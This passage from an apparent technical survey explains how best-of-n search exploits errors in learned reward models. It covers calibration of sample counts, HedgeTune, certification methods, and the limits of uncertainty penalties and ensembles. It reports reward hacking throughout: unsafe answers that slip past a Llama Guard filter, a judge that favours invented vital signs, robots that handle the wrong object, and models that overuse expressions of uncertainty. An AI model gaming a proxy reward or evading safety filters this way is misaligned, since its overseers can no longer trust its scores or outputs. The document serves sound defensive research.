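2. For each prompt, find the top-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers and among all 256.
3. Ask trusted raters to accept or reject each of these winners, without showing them its score or n.
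4. At each n, subtract the share of accepted winners from their average learned reward. This is the gap.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on each gap, and subtract it from the average learned reward to get a cautious forecast.
6. Choose the n with the highest forecast, and use its bound as the margin when comparing the search with a fallback.

Raters judge about 1,600 answers instead of 2,000, because quadrupling the number of answers leaves the winner unchanged a quarter of the time. The numbers in this table are invented.

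| n | Average learned reward | Share accepted | Gap | Upper bound on gap | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Each bound adds about 0.05 to the gap, which is 2.33 standard errors if the gap's standard deviation across prompts is 0.45. Adding this much gives at least a 95% chance that all five bounds hold at once.

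The team would choose n = 16 with a margin of 0.13. It cannot tell from the data whether 16 is better than 64, but 16 takes less compute. If the team used n = 256, it would need a margin of 0.32. If it kept the margin of 0.07 from n = 1, it would forecast an acceptance rate of 84%, although raters accept only 64% of the winners.

If a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, the team can label all 256 answers to each prompt. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such pool gives the average true reward at every n up to its size, but guarantees nothing for larger n. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% of answers can change average quality by at most 2.5% of the reward range at n = 256, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues' formula extrapolated well to n = 60,000, but Dorner and colleagues' verifiers agreed at low n and then diverged,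 so a team can't know in advance whether its own results will extrapolate.

The team also has to recalibrate when it changes the system. In one of Gui and colleagues' experiments, a reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline afterwards. With only the answer, it peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. There was no clear decline when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the change of format may have caused the drop.

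### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

A grid of five values locates the peak only roughly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate it with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It replaces each learned reward with the rank from the first section, here written u. If r*(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u, best-of-n has an average true reward of ∫₀¹ r*(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du. At a peak, the derivative with respect to n is zero, which gives

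∫₀¹ r*(u)·(1 + n log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks u above e^(−1/n) and negative below, so raising n shifts probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At n = 16, the dividing line is the 94th percentile. HedgeTune looks for the n at which this shift stops increasing the expected true reward.

In the paper's toy example, the true reward r*(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best answers are at about the 92nd percentile and the top-ranked ones are worthless. The average true reward is 0.19 with one sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.12 with 256. HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and tune the temperature of soft best-of-n. In the paper's experiments, this reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat.

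HedgeTune does not need the language model's probabilities, and it needs true rewards only once, for a set of sample answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a slower, stronger reward model can supply these rewards. Their main experiment used such a model to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million answers. Human raters could not score that many, and they would waste most of their time on randomly chosen answers, because finding a peak near n = 256 requires labels above the 99.6th percentile. Only about 40 of 10,000 random answers would be in that range. An AI judge is cheaper, but if it shares the reward model's errors, HedgeTune will recommend too large an n.

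*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the idea to several models at once and uses a small number of calibration samples. For maths problems, it needs only the reference answers.

The average true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it does so at most once, whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, as are those above the 99.9th, and all others are worth 0. The average is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.64 at n = 1,024, and HedgeTune could return either 3 or the low point at 45. Gui and colleagues prove that the average cannot change direction more often than r*(u) does. A team should therefore check the true reward on both sides of any n that HedgeTune returns.

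Gui and colleagues also tested whether a cap chosen on one half of the data helps on the other half. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing short Python programs. A cap raised accuracy by an average of 9 points in those six, but by less than 1 point across all 65. Most of these reward models needed no cap at n = 32. The spread of the top scores did not predict which models needed one, so a team still needs labels to find out. But ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as the new statistic did.

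### Certifying a setting

Sometimes a team has to keep failures below a limit instead of maximizing average quality. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general method for this. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, the method tests the hypothesis that a candidate setting's true failure rate exceeds the limit, and repeats this for each candidate. It certifies the settings for which the test rejects that hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests.

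Suppose the limit is 5% and the team has 400 labelled winners at each of five values of n. To be 95% sure that all its certificates are correct, it can run each test at the 1% level. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer failures in 400 would be 0.9%, so the team can certify a setting only if it has at most 10 failures. With invented counts of 9, 6, 5, 8 and 17 failures, the team could certify every n except 256, which had 17, and then choose the certified n with the highest average quality. A team that instead accepts any setting with a measured rate below 5% will break its limit more often than it intended, because some settings look safe by luck.

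Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that tolerates more failures. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes it as choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case below the limit. If each case either fails or doesn't, the team picks the lowest threshold at which the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of prompts plus one, is at most 5%. With 400 prompts, this allows 19 failures. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The score needed to avoid a fallback meets this condition because raising it only removes answers, but the number of samples, n, doesn't, because failures can fall and then rise as n grows.

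According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), such guarantees hold however poor the original model is. But future cases must resemble the calibration set, as with the robot maps in the previous section, and users who try to break the system violate this condition. If a system passes difficult cases from one model to the next, the team should also calibrate the whole chain, because guarantees for separate stages don't ensure that the complete system meets its limit (*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, 2026).

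### When failures are rare

If no winner fails, a certificate needs about log(1/δ) divided by the limit in labelled winners, where δ is the tolerated chance of a false certificate. With δ at 1%, that is about 460 labelled winners at each n for a limit of 1%, 4,600 for a limit of 0.1%, and 460,000 for a limit of one in 100,000. A single failure raises these numbers by 44%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling would take too many samples. It estimates these rates by multiplying the chances of passing each in a series of score levels. For instance, a team could estimate a probability of one in a million from six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing, using a few hundred samples per stage. This works only if the score rises as outputs get closer to failure.

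Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then measures how fast these probabilities rise from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%. It uses 1,000 prompts to predict the worst cases among 100,000. The paper reports accurate forecasts for several kinds of harmful behaviour but says they can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts. The method also forecasts only the effect of more prompts. It doesn't cover the effect of more search per prompt, which changes the answers themselves.

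### When search exploits the uncertainty estimate

Calibration can set the size of an uncertainty penalty, but the penalized score is still a learned proxy, as discussed in the section on best-of-n methods. More search therefore finds more answers with a high learned reward and an uncertainty estimate that is too low.

In this invented example, the system chooses between three answers.

| Answer | Learned reward | Estimated uncertainty | True reward | Penalized score, λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
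|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Bad, looks unfamiliar | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| Bad, looks familiar | 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The penalty removes the bad answer that looks unfamiliar, but no value of λ makes the system choose the good answer over the bad one that looks familiar. That bad answer has a lower estimated uncertainty than the good one, so its lead grows from 3 points to 5 as λ rises from 0 to 4.

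If one answer in 10,000 is of this kind, a best-of-16 sample contains one 0.2% of the time, so a team that tests λ = 2 at n = 16 will conclude that the penalty works. The chance is still only 5% at n = 512, where Yu and colleagues stopped testing the penalty weight. It reaches 10% at n = 1,024 and 63% at n = 10,000.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) found in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that learned safety filters have the same weakness. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful or manipulative prompts, removed those that the safety model Llama Guard rejected, and returned the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Another classifier then judged whether that answer was safe. The share of returned answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256 draws. In most of the failures with 256 draws, a safe answer was available,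 but an unsafe answer that the filter had missed scored higher.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. A small number of models will sometimes agree by chance. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors, their measured spread is less than a third of the true spread for about 2% of answers. The chance of at least one such answer is 29% among 16 answers, and 1,024 answers contain about 22 on average. With 20 models, this would happen for fewer than one answer in a million.

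Adding models to an ensemble does not reduce errors that all of them make. Suppose every model overrates long answers by 2 points, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty for long answers is then about 0.2, however many models it contains. A designer would need λ = 10 to cover the shared error, but this would also subtract 2 points from short answers, which don't have that error.

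*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported promising early results. It found no overoptimization in best-of-n, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, when answers were ranked by the lowest score in the ensemble or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the plain average still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty.

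*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, tested ensembles in the same year and found that they reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members shared some mistakes. In robot control, Lutter and colleagues (2021) found that ensembles were not enough to stop planners from exploiting errors in a learned model.

Recent work still depends on uncertainty tracking error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among value networks and among human annotators, and assumes that the reward error stays below some function of these two measures. Shared errors violate this assumption. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), a paper on control, stops simulated runs where uncertainty is high. It reports that uncertainty indicates model error well if the model has enough capacity. Without that capacity,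 agreement among models is little evidence that they are right. For example, if a designer fits straight lines to a curved relationship, more data makes the lines converge on the same wrong answer.

Errors can also come from the labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies networks that estimate a model's chance of finishing a partial solution correctly. The estimates were too high when a weaker model had to finish the solution, especially on unfamiliar problems. The members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would probably agree on the inflated estimates.

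### The cost of too much caution

A large penalty makes a system choose familiar answers over better ones. Suppose a routine answer is worth 5 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an original one is worth 9 with an uncertainty of 2. If both scores are right, the system loses 4 points of value whenever λ is above 2.2. A cap on n also loses value. In the earlier example with normal errors, a team that stopped at 16 samples would give up almost half the value that 1,024 samples would have brought.

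Caution can make a system less safe. When Wachi and colleagues repeated their experiment with Skywork, a better reward model, the share of unsafe answers fell as n grew, reaching 6.8% at n = 256. A version of InferenceTimePessimism returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time. The method had limited the damage from search with the weaker reward model, but here it kept the system from making full use of scores that usually favoured safe answers.

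Systems can also refuse too often, as the tuned threshold in *Lost in the Fallback* showed. *UCPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training. If a model earns some reward for saying it is uncertain, this can become the easiest way to score on hard tasks, and the model may learn to say it about everything.

### What else the same effort could buy

A better scorer often helps more than a larger margin. In the example with normal errors, halving the size of the errors raises the winner's average true value from 2.3 to 2.9 at n = 1,024. With the old scorer, the team would need about 30,000 samples to get the same result, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not help.

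Extra training data from ordinary answers improves a scorer slowly. If the peak true reward is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises it by only 4%. Labels on the answers that optimization favours can improve the scorer much more. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes and overrated those with invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the model against the new judge. At least three invented vital signs appeared in 19.8% of the final notes when the eight labelled notes came from the untrained model, and in 1.0% when most of them came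 from a model already optimized against the faulty judge. A stronger AI model, not doctors, supplied the labels.

Labelling only the winners is the right way to measure a gap but may not be enough to repair the scorer. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. Labelling the optimized outputs corrected the judge's scores only for the most overrated kind, which left the others for the next round of optimization to exploit. Their method also samples outputs from the optimized model but gives extra weight to those it still rarely produces. It corrected the scores for all four kinds with 64 labels. On the clinical notes, where the errors were more alike, labelling the optimized outputs worked at least as well.

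Some repairs need no labels. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from a visual reward model. Training made the robots succeed more often, but it also made them handle the wrong object more often. They did so because handling the wrong object looks like progress and scores higher than most failures. A team can find this problem before training by checking how the reward model scores the untrained robot's failures. The repair was to edit the video frames to put objects not named in the instruction back in their original places, then score the attempt again.

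The system can also hand doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −10, and a reviewer always finds the correct answer, but using one subtracts 0.4. The system should then answer alone only if its chance of being right is above 96%. This threshold does not depend on n, but the system's estimate of that chance has to be accurate for winning answers at the n in use. Review also becomes burdensome at scale, since handing over 5% of a million daily requests would mean 50,000 reviews a day.

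Reviewers who see only the cases the system marks as uncertain will miss bad answers that look familiar, so the team should also send them a random sample of ordinary winners. In the invented example at n = 1,024, about 10 of every 100 winners would be bad answers of this kind, so even a small sample would reveal the problem. It would also give the team labels for answers chosen with the amount of search used in deployment.
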